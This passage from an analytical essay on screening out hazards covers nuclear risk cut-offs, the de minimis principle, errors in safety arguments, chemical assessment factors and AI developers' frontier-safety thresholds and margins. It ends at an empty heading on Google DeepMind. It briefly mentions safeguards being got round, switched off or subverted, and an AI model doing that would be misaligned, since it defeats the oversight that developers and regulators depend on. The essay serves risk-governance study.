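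Anthropic applied the standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it had not determined whether the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore added Level 3 protections, which included security against theft of the model and safeguards aimed at requests about such weapons. Anthropic still ruled out the need for the next level of protection for Opus 4, and the need for Level 3 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

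OpenAI followed in July 2025. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it launched with a "High" cyber rating. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes this rating as a precaution too.

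OpenAI then applied the standard to the top level of its framework. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company "cannot rule out" a "Critical" rating for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. Its framework requires safeguards for "Critical" models during development, whereas a "High" rating mainly restricts release. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" level. It began a limited release on 3 September, with the full cyber capabilities reserved for a small group of testers.

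The precaution in Astra's case was right, at least by OpenAI's own later assessment. If the company had waited for proof, its staff would have kept using a "Critical" model for more than three weeks under controls designed for a less dangerous one. The biological ratings of 2025 are harder to judge. The null result in Hong and colleagues' trial is consistent with those ratings being false positives, but the interval is too wide to show that they were.

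The standard's ratio of false positives to capable models caught depends on the quality of the test. In the earlier example with 40 per cent sensitivity, 915 of 1,000 models pass, and 60 of those are capable. A developer that adds safeguards to all 915 does so unnecessarily for 855, or about 14 for each capable model. With 80 per cent sensitivity, the ratio is about 43 to one. The policy is worthwhile if missing a capable model is more than 14 times as bad as safeguarding a harmless one, or 43 times with the more sensitive test. That is very likely true for harms that could kill thousands of people, but it may not be for smaller harms.

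Legitimate users bear much of the burden. A filter that blocks help with weapons also blocks some vaccine researchers, and limits on cyber capabilities hinder people trying to repair software. The rating also becomes less informative to outsiders, because "High" may mean either "dangerous" or "not yet shown to be safe." If a developer rates every new model this way, its staff may start to treat the rating as a formality.

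Requiring safeguards until the developer rules a hazard out gives it a commercial reason to pay for a better test, because a weak one leaves the restrictions in place. If safeguards applied only after a positive test, the developer would gain from a weak test, which seldom finds anything. The better incentive depends on someone being able to reject a poor test, but in all of these cases the developer itself decided whether it had ruled the hazard out.

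## Numerical cut-offs, accumulated risk and mistaken arguments

Nuclear assessors who have no qualitative ground for dropping a hazard can still drop it if they show that it adds very little risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) gives two numerical tests, and a hazard has to meet only one of them:

- The hazard contributes less than 10⁻⁶ a year, or one in a million, to the core damage frequency (CDF).
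- The event that the plant's designers allowed for has a frequency below 10⁻⁵ a year, and if it happened it would damage the core with a probability below 0.1.

Either test requires a bounding analysis, so a more accurate calculation should only lower the result.

The second test is a shortcut to the first, since 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶. But the NRC's wording covers only the event the plant is designed for, and a larger event may do far more damage. Suppose floods reach the design level nine times in a million years and then damage the core with a probability of 0.05. Floods a metre higher come twice in a million years and almost always damage it. The hazard meets the second test, yet the higher floods alone damage the core about 2 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, twice what the first test allows. EPRI tells assessors to use a lower cut-off where a slightly stronger event could cause a sudden jump in damage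 (a "cliff edge"), which helps if they know where that jump occurs.

### Why safer plants get a stricter cut-off

A cut-off of 10⁻⁶ a year makes sense only in relation to a plant's total risk. Fiely and colleagues at Westinghouse trace it to another NRC guideline, which says a plant's total core damage frequency (CDF) should stay below about 10⁻⁴ a year if its owner uses risk estimates to support changes to its licence. A hazard at the cut-off would account for one per cent of that limit.

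At a newer plant, the same hazard could add more risk than almost everything else. Westinghouse's AP1000 has an estimated CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year from internal events, mainly equipment failures and human error. An external hazard that contributed 9 × 10⁻⁷ a year would meet the old test despite adding more than twice as much as all internal events combined. The NRC therefore wants assessors to adjust the cut-off to the baseline when a new design's internal-events CDF is below 10⁻⁶ a year. EPRI also warns that its numbers suit the reactors operating in about 2015.

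The NRC does not say what the adjusted number should be. Fiely and colleagues take one per cent of 10⁻⁶, which gives 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. Strictly, one per cent of the AP1000's own figure would be lower, at 4 × 10⁻⁹.

Westinghouse complains that a safer reactor creates more work for its owner. Meteorites are no more likely to hit an AP1000 than an old plant, and people living nearby have no reason to fear them more. A fixed cut-off would do if regulators wanted to know only whether a plant was safe enough. But owners also use the total risk estimate to argue for relaxing other requirements, and an estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ that omits a hazard of 9 × 10⁻⁷ is too low by a factor of three. The stricter cut-off prevents omissions this large, so the total stays roughly right.

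### Meteorites, solar flares and a volcano

The meteorite calculation is a good example of a bounding analysis. Fiely and colleagues start from a formula for how many objects larger than a given size hit the Earth each year:

frequency = 1.8368 × 10⁻⁶ × *L*^(−2.354), where *L* is the diameter in kilometres

For objects 25 to 50 metres across, this gives 0.00873 a year, or about one in 115 years. An impact simulator shows that the blast would exceed 100 miles an hour up to 24 kilometres from the impact. Fiely and colleagues assume that this wind speed destroys the plant, though newer plants can probably withstand it. Each strike therefore devastates about 1,800 of the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, and multiplying the frequency by that share gives 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ a year at any one site. They repeat the calculation for the other size classes and reach a total of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ a year.

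They treat objects above 1.5 kilometres the same way, but note that this may be optimistic because such an impact would affect the whole planet. Counting all of these impacts, wherever they landed, would raise the class's contribution from 0.08 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ and the total for meteorites to about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷.

Their volcano example is a super-eruption at Yellowstone, which has an estimated frequency of one in 730,000 years. They expect it would completely destroy a plant within 60 miles.

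| Hazard | Contribution to CDF per year | Droppable at 10⁻⁶? | Droppable at 10⁻⁸? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar flares | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes | No |
| Meteorites, as calculated | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes | No |
| Meteorites, if the largest count wherever they land | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes | No |
| Yellowstone super-eruption, plant within 60 miles | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | No | No |

The result for solar flares is uncertain because it depends on a rough estimate of one in a million for the chance that a grid failure leads to core damage. If the true chance is below 4.8 in ten million, flares fall under the new cut-off after all. The estimate is rounded to the nearest power of ten, which is too imprecise to determine whether flares are above or below the cut-off.

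Grabaskas, Chen and Denning (2022), in *The Regulatory Treatment of Low Frequency External Events*, explain why more work may not settle the question either. The rarer an event, the further it lies beyond the historical record, and the more uncertain its frequency and strength. Very severe events also disable almost everything at once, so the accident is nearly as frequent as the event itself, and any error in the event's frequency carries over to the accident's. The licensing approach they examined for advanced reactors covers accident sequences in detail down to 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. This cut-off is fifty times higher than 10⁻⁸, though the two are not directly comparable because it applies to single sequences rather than a hazard's whole contribution.

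### Dropping events because they are too destructive

Fiely and colleagues suggest three solutions. One is to compare a hazard with the plant's CDF from all hazards, which is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ for the AP1000, instead of its CDF from internal events alone. The cut-off would rise to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. This would hardly help with their own examples, because meteorites would still be well above the cut-off and flares very slightly above it. Oddly, it would also let a plant's owner ignore a larger meteorite risk if the plant had a greater risk from earthquakes.

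Another suggestion is to stop refining estimates of how often events occur that would destroy any reactor, however well designed. Fiely and colleagues support this with the NRC's health objectives, which limit the risk of death that reactor accidents may add for people living nearby to 0.1 per cent of their risk from other accidents, with a similar limit for cancer. They argue that the event itself would probably kill more of these people than the reactor would.

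The boldest proposal is to drop events that would certainly damage the core and would also devastate an area much larger than the plant's surroundings. The relevant measure is the harm the plant adds, which is the frequency of the event multiplied by the difference between the harm with the reactor and the harm without it. The proposal is therefore sound in an extreme case, such as a meteorite that kills everyone the reactor could have hurt, because the difference is zero.

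Few events go that far. Fiely and colleagues themselves say that a 1.5-kilometre meteorite puts a large fraction of the world's population at risk of death. The survivors would have to deal with any radioactive release when evacuation and medical care had largely broken down. Wind could also carry radioactive material well beyond the 60 miles that a super-eruption would destroy. A global event would hit hundreds of reactors, and each owner could truthfully say that its plant added little to the disaster. If all of them screened out the event for that reason, nobody would assess the combined release.

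The proposal does not even solve the problem that prompted it. Fiely and colleagues concede that meteorites stay above the new cut-off after they remove the largest class. About half the total comes from objects of 25 to 50 metres, and nearly everyone outside a 24-kilometre radius would survive the impact of one.

A better argument for ending the analysis is that no decision depends on it. If no affordable design could survive the event, a more precise frequency will not change the design. This justifies no longer refining the estimate, but the estimate still belongs in the total. The owner would be accepting a risk that it cannot reduce, and that should be recorded.

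### Small risks that add up

A separate cut-off for each hazard puts no limit on their sum. Suppose twenty hazards each contribute 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Each one meets the 10⁻⁶ test with room to spare, but frequencies this small simply add up:

20 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁵ per year

That is ten times what the test allows for a single hazard. At an old plant it would be a tenth of the 10⁻⁴ guideline, which is uncomfortable but tolerable. At an AP1000 it would be more than four times the plant's whole estimated risk, and none of it would appear in the estimate. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁸, twenty hazards at half the limit would add only 10⁻⁷, or about five per cent of the AP1000's estimated risk. Accumulation is therefore another reason for the NRC's adjustment, one that Fiely and colleagues do not discuss.

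The combined risk of dropped hazards is usually much smaller than the worst case, since most lie far below the cut-off and bounding analyses overstate them. Assessors can check this by keeping a running total, as the NRC's guide has them do for fires inside the plant. They may drop a room or compartment from detailed analysis because its estimated contribution is small, but they keep the estimate and add it to the plant's total fire risk. They also reconsider every dropped compartment when they study fires that spread between compartments. The guide's section on screening other hazards has no such instruction, though nothing in the method prevents assessors from keeping a running total there too. The total cannot include hazards dropped on qualitative grounds, because those have no numerical risk estimate.

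How assessors divide up a hazard can also determine whether they screen it out. Of the 17 meteorite classes, only the one for 25 to 50 metres exceeds 10⁻⁸ by itself. An assessor who treated each class as a separate hazard could drop the other 16, then split the last into four narrower classes of about 0.8 × 10⁻⁸ each and drop those too, although the danger from meteorites would be unchanged. Fiely and colleagues avoid this by adding the classes together before comparing the total with the cut-off. However, a numerical cut-off alone does not define what counts as a single hazard.

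### Whether a small risk can be ignored

Philosophers and risk analysts discuss the general form of this problem as the de minimis principle, which holds that people may ignore a risk if it is small enough. Someone who applies the principle removes a risk before weighing it, as an assessor does when screening out a hazard. Some versions define "small enough" by probability alone, others by probability multiplied by severity. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) reject all of them in *Against the De Minimis Principle*.

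Their main objection is a dilemma about scale. Suppose a chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of death, and ten million people in a thousand towns are exposed to it. In a town of 10,000, the expected number of deaths is 0.01, which the residents may reasonably call negligible. If every town does so, about ten people will die, and the chance of no deaths is less than one in 20,000. Applied town by town, the principle allows people to ignore a risk that is almost certain to kill someone.

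The alternative is to apply the principle to the whole population. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a regulator would then also have to consider future generations and every other chemical that people may later introduce. Nobody can do that, and the principle would no longer save effort, which was its main attraction. If regulators may choose either scale, they can pick the one that gives the answer they want.

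Other criteria for dismissing risks are no better. One proposal is to ignore any risk whose effects nobody could later detect. Lundgren and Stefánsson repeat a counterexample by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each raise the risk of death by half a percentage point, from starting levels of almost zero, 1 per cent and 10 per cent. Investigators could identify the victims of the first substance. The third kills just as many people, but its deaths would be indistinguishable from random variation.

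Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to ignoring a risk completely, even when the scale is clear. They imagine two playground paints that are identical except that one has a tiny chance of causing cancer in children with a rare condition. If that chance falls below the threshold, the principle treats the paints as equally good. But the safe paint is at least as good in every outcome and better in one, so anyone choosing between them should take it.

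Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defended the principle as a tool of practical risk analysis. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, replied by raising the dilemma about scale again. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tried to repair the principle differently, by replacing the probability threshold with one for abnormality. Roughly, an event is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. A particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but its winning would not be abnormal, because some ticket has to win. Splitting a hazard into pieces does not defeat this test, since at least one piece will be as normal as the whole.

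*Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2023) raises three objections to Smith's version, mainly to its reliance on the de minimis principle at all. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* responds to them and suggests some modifications. His approach is also difficult for safety assessors to apply, because somebody must judge how abnormal an event is, and experts used to a system may find its failures more surprising than they should.

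The criticism is strong against the principle as a rule of ideal decision-making, which is how Lundgren and Stefánsson mean it, but weaker against a cut-off that only determines where assessors spend their time. A reactor has one site and a finite list of hazards, so its owner can decide how much risk the dropped hazards may contribute together and divide that amount among them. If 68 hazards may add no more than 10⁻⁶ in total, each may add about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The paint example still shows that a hazard below the cut-off justifies a precaution that costs nothing.

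### The chance that the argument is wrong

A very small estimate has another weakness, which concerns the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is

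P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

The first term is the report's estimate, reduced slightly because the argument may be flawed. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in that case.

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in 100 million. It has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is one in 1,000. Then

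P(*X*) ≈ 10⁻⁸ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a hundred times the stated figure, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. A more refined calculation that lowered the stated figure to one in a trillion would leave the total risk almost unchanged. To dismiss this hazard at a cut-off of 10⁻⁸, an assessor has to make the argument more reliable or show that little would happen if the argument failed.

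An unknown flaw could just as well have made an estimate of 30 per cent too high as too low. But when the estimate is one in 100 million, nearly any alternative value is higher, because there is almost no room below it.

Ord and colleagues' main case is particle colliders, which some people feared could create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability of catastrophe below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the physics is right, it may well support that figure, but no human reasoning is reliable enough to establish it. The collider has since run without a catastrophe, but this would almost certainly have happened even if the risk had been one in a million.

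### Estimating the chance of a flaw

Ord and colleagues look for data on how often careful work goes wrong. About 6 in 100,000 papers in biomedical journals are retracted, but one statistical study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this estimate as a lower bound on the share of papers that are flawed, since many flawed papers are never retracted. The estimate comes from medicine, and other sciences may have different rates.

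They also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail:

- **Theory.** In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside.
- **Model.** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
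- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 after one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, so Ord and colleagues suggest a rate of one error per 1,000 simple calculations. Even a low error rate matters when an argument has many steps. One analysis for an earlier American collider put the danger below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, but the argument took about 30 steps. Even if the chance of error at each step were only one in 10,000, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

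Screening calculations can also contain errors. The rows of Fiely and colleagues' meteorite table add up to about 6.6 × 10⁻⁸, but the stated total is 6.15 × 10⁻⁸. They also corrected an earlier version of the paper that gave their proposed cut-off as 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁸, a hundredfold error. Neither error affects their conclusions.

Flawed arguments quite often reach correct conclusions, so the flaw rate alone is a poor guide to how often the conclusions are wrong. Five years after the American collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a serious flaw in the case for its safety. The case had relied on the Earth's survival so far, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. After they corrected for this, their limit on the risk was below 10⁻¹² a year, lower than the earlier one. The experts had missed the flaw but were still right that the collider was safe.

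### Can critics inflate the risk at will?

A determined critic can use the second term of the formula to put any risk at one in 100, simply by claiming a 10 per cent chance that the safety argument is flawed and a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it is. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how probable disaster is when an argument fails, and there are no statistics for estimating that probability, as there are for the flaw rate.

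They answer the objection that this would forbid everything by arguing that some actions have no plausible route to disaster. Dropping a pencil could conceivably end the world, but so could keeping hold of it, and the two possibilities cancel out. This argument works for pencils but not for a new reactor or AI model, where a route to harm is at least imaginable and doing nothing is usually safer with respect to that harm.

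Evidence that does not depend on the disputed argument is a better way to limit the second term. Suppose reactors have run for 10,000 reactor-years without a certain kind of accident. By the rule of three, its frequency is probably below 3 in 10,000 a year, even if the safety argument is worthless. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in 1,000, the second term can hardly exceed 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year. A critic who proposes a larger number has to explain why the record is misleading. Ord and colleagues similarly suggest checking whether the method correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents.

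A second argument can shrink the term further. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The later safety study for the Large Hadron Collider used this approach. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably behave in a way that made existing evidence from space apply to them, and that old, dense stars would not have survived if such black holes were dangerous. But two arguments often share data, assumptions or authors, which reduces the gain.

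Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own approach. If someone estimates a risk at one in a billion and the approach would put it at one in a million, they should raise their estimate to about one in ten million, even if they are 90 per cent sure that the approach is mistaken.

A related worry is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands action by citing a tiny probability of enormous harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this has little bearing on AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. That is a reasonable answer for the overall danger, but a weaker one for a developer's list of separate hazards, because experts who give a high figure for AI as a whole may think most individual routes to disaster very unlikely, and because their figures are disputed judgements.

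### Why AI has no such cut-off

AI developers and regulators have no established equivalent of 10⁻⁶ a year. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, where government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies must show that they stay within it. It finds that AI companies mainly govern themselves, with loosely defined conditions that may lead to loosely defined action. The EU's rules have since imposed obligations, but the Code of Practice still leaves each provider to decide how much risk it accepts.

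The lack of a regulator only partly explains why AI has no frequency cut-off like the one for reactor core damage. Core damage is convenient to count because most serious reactor accidents pass through it, and engineers can estimate its frequency from records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Nobody has found a comparable event that comes before cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and loss of control alike, and developers replace models too quickly for anyone to build up similar failure records. OpenAI's figures for severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, specify how bad an outcome must be but not how often it may happen.

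A hypothetical calculation shows how low an AI cut-off might have to be. Suppose a government tolerated one AI catastrophe in 10,000 years from all sources. If there were ten developers with two advanced models each, and ten hazards per model, an equal share for each of the 200 combinations would be 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Tests alone cannot exclude harms that rare, so the developer would also need an argument that the risk was below the cut-off. If that argument had a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk in that case would have to be below one in 2,000 a year, and there is no long operating record to support such a claim. Each new developer would also reduce the share, which is a practical example of Lundgren and Stefánsson's problem of scale.

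Behrens and Özcan propose strict thresholds within a full system of risk assessment, modelled on older industries. The "PRA for AI" method of Wisakanto and colleagues would supply the estimates of likelihood and severity that a threshold needs, though largely from expert judgement. Because these estimates are so uncertain, a sharp cut-off would mostly reward developers for optimistic ones. Rough estimates could still be useful for keeping a running total of the risk from hazards a developer has dismissed, which would show when many small risks had added up to a large one.

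Behrens and Özcan note that numerical limits play a smaller part in British nuclear regulation, which requires an operator to reduce each risk until any further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it was worth. Under such a rule, an AI developer could drop a hazard with a low estimated risk only after showing that another month of testing, or one more safeguard, would be disproportionately expensive for the risk it removed.

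## Safety margins at the screening stage

Numerical cut-offs and rules that weigh cost against risk both need an estimate of the risk. If assessors suspect the estimate may be wrong, they can require it to fall well below the limit before they dismiss the hazard. This gap is a safety margin, the distance between a system's estimated state and the point at which harm becomes possible.

Let *T* be the level at which harm becomes possible and *x* the estimated level. The margin, as a ratio, is *T*/*x*. If assessors require a margin of *m*, they may drop the hazard only when

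*x* ≤ *T*/*m*

If harm starts at 8 and the required margin is a factor of 4, the estimate has to be 2 or less. Engineers also state margins as differences, such as a metre of wall above the highest expected water level.

### Margins, pessimistic assumptions and bounding analyses

Assessors have other ways to be cautious, which are easy to confuse. For example, water might enter a pump room at 6 metres, while the best estimate of the highest flood is 4 metres.

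- A pessimistic assumption changes one input. The assessor assumes that the flood arrives at an unusually high tide, which raises the estimate to 4.5 metres.
- A bounding analysis sets every input at its worst plausible value, which gives 5.2 metres. If the assessor has done it correctly, the real flood will be no higher.
- A margin leaves the estimate alone and lowers the limit. With a margin of 1 metre, the assessor drops the flood only if the estimate is 5 metres or less.

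The bounding estimate is below 6 metres but fails the test with the margin. Whether to ask for both a bounding estimate and a margin depends on what the bounding analysis leaves uncertain. The analysis covers errors in the inputs that the assessor thought to include, but not a missing input, such as the waves at Le Blayais, or a later change, such as silt that raises the river bed. A margin can absorb some of the effect of missing inputs and later changes.

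Using both cautious inputs and a safety margin can count the same uncertainty twice. If a result is the product of four inputs and each is twice too high, the result is 16 times too high, and adding a margin of ten makes the test 160 times stricter than the assessor may have intended. Such a test would rarely dismiss a dangerous hazard, but it would also fail to screen out many harmless ones. Staff may then quietly choose milder inputs to get sensible answers, and nobody will know how much caution is left. Assessors can avoid this by recording which uncertainty each assumption or margin covers.

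### Cliff edges

A margin is most valuable near a cliff edge, where a slightly stronger event does far more damage. Suppose a flood of 5.9 metres reaches the same plant five times in a million years. The pump room stays dry, so the probability of core damage is 0.01. The flood therefore adds 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year to the core damage frequency, a twentieth of the usual cut-off. If the water is really 20 centimetres higher, it disables the pumps and core damage is nearly certain. The flood then adds 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, five times the cut-off.

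Where damage rises gradually, the same error might raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.012, and the decision would stand. Near the edge, errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If the water is 20 centimetres lower than expected, the risk barely changes, but if it is 20 centimetres higher, the risk is a hundred times greater. If both errors are equally likely, the average risk is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is fifty times the original estimate and above the cut-off.

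This is why EPRI has assessors lower the cut-off near a cliff edge. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁸, they would keep the flood in the example. A margin in metres is more direct, since assessors could keep any flood that comes within half a metre of the room. But this works only if they know where the edge is, while the lower cut-off also helps when they know there is an edge but cannot locate it precisely.

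### How chemical regulators use a pessimistic first tier

Chemical regulation probably has the clearest design for margins at the screening stage. Regulators face tens of thousands of substances and cannot ask for years of testing on each, so they assess them in tiers. The first tier uses little data and large margins. Its errors are therefore mostly false positives, which later tiers can correct with better data.

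The European Chemicals Agency, which runs the EU's chemical registration system, publishes default safety margins for fresh water, called assessment factors. An assessor divides the lowest concentration from the relevant laboratory tests by the factor to get the predicted no-effect concentration, below which the assessor expects no harm to life in the water.

| Test results available | Default factor |
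|---|---|
| Short-term results for fish, invertebrates and algae | 1,000 |
| The same, plus one long-term result for fish or invertebrates | 100 |
| Long-term results for two of the three groups | 50 |
| Long-term results for all three groups | 10 |

A short-term result is typically the concentration that kills or otherwise affects half the organisms within a few days. The factor of 1,000 allows for differences between laboratories, between species, between short and long exposure, and between a tank and a river. Long-term tests remove part of that uncertainty, so the factor applied to their results is lower.

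Consider a substance whose lowest short-term result is 1 milligram per litre. Dividing by 1,000 gives 1 microgram per litre. If the assessor expects 5 micrograms per litre in the river, the substance fails the first tier. The manufacturer then pays for long-term tests on all three groups, and the lowest concentration without an effect is 200 micrograms per litre. Dividing by 10 gives 20 micrograms per litre, which is four times the expected level, so the first-tier result was a false positive and the assessor can drop the concern.

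Even a factor of 1,000 can be too small. Ethinylestradiol, the synthetic hormone in many contraceptive pills, kills fish in short tests only at around a milligram per litre or more, so dividing by 1,000 at the first tier would put the safe level at roughly a microgram per litre. Canadian researchers added it to an experimental lake at about 5 nanograms per litre, about a two-hundredth of that level. The male fathead minnows became feminised, and within a few years the population had almost disappeared. The short tests measured death, but the hormone did its damage by preventing reproduction, and no ordinary margin makes up for measuring the wrong effect. European guidance on medicines therefore allows assessors to send hormonally active substances to detailed assessment regardless of the concentration expected in the water.

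### The margin in the EU Code of Practice

The EU has a margin rule for AI as well. Measure 4.1 of the Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires providers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. For each such risk, a provider normally defines tiers of model capability. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The margin has to take three kinds of uncertainty into account:

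- **The source of the risk.** The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- **The assessment.** Testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
- **The mitigations.** Someone may get round the safeguards, switch them off or subvert them.

The first uncertainty grows with the time since the test, while the second is present from the start. The third matters only if the provider relies on safeguards, so a provider that claims its model is incapable of the harm needs a margin only for the first two. The uncertainties can also overlap. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, count some inadequate safeguards as risk sources, so a provider that follows this usage should avoid allowing for the same weak filter twice.

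Past assessments give some reason for generous margins. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR has since estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. The forecast and the estimate may not measure exactly the same thing, but a provider whose own forecasts were this far off would need a wider margin next time.

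The Code sets no size for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate" for the risk. No single number would suit both weapons and manipulation, but leaving the size open lets a provider choose a thin margin and call it appropriate. The AI Office has some means of checking, because providers must give details of their margins in the report on each model. Providers must also estimate in their frameworks when they expect a model to exceed the highest tier that any of their models has reached. If a provider expects that in four months and plans its next full test in six, the AI Office can see that the test would come too late.

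A more serious gap in the rule is that providers apply the margin only to risks they have already identified as systemic. They need no margin when they drop a hazard at the identification stage, although mistakes there are the hardest to find later.

### How Anthropic's buffer disappeared

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a numerical margin in "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by improvements in the efficiency of the algorithms. Tripling both counts as a ninefold increase. Anthropic was to design its tests with a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed would still be below the dangerous level with six times the effective compute. It was to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. Because the buffer was larger than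 the growth between tests, it left some room for error.

Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in October 2024. It explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer confidently. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the model. Anthropic also extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

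Anthropic (2026) also admits, on its page of policy updates, that while the rule was in force, its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer. Staff relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company thought this posed minimal risk because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

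Both changes had sensible reasons, since a buffer that nobody can measure gives false comfort and a rushed test may miss more than a late one. But together they left outsiders with a longer interval and no number to compare it with. A fixed-ratio buffer also runs out sooner as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, an illustrative rate that Anthropic uses in the current policy, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. At double the rate of progress, which Anthropic equates with 81-fold growth, it lasts about five months.

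Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, with a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. The policy contains no numerical buffer. It separates Anthropic's own plans from safety recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

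Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) affects how useful a safety margin is, because an early warning helps only if someone acts on it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thinks it is better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. That is fair, but it is now less certain what will happen when a model reaches a threshold.

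### A threshold that looks ahead

The current policy has one forward-looking element, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company treats the threshold as met if it observes *or expects* AI capabilities to advance at double the earlier rate, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration seems likely. Counting expected progress provides a margin because the company does not have to wait until a model has crossed the line.

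Anthropic used this provision in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which the company declared the threshold met, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the filing was about where the research was heading.

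METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in force then. An early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger, so low risk at the crossing is a good sign. But if the developer recognises the crossing months late, it loses those months from the time the margin was meant to provide. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much time was lost, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

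Anthropic has also changed the definition of the threshold twice since February. In July it specified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI, reasoning that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. Still, a developer can increase its apparent margin by moving the threshold as well as by holding back the model, and outsiders can tell which has happened only if there is a published record of changes.

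### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

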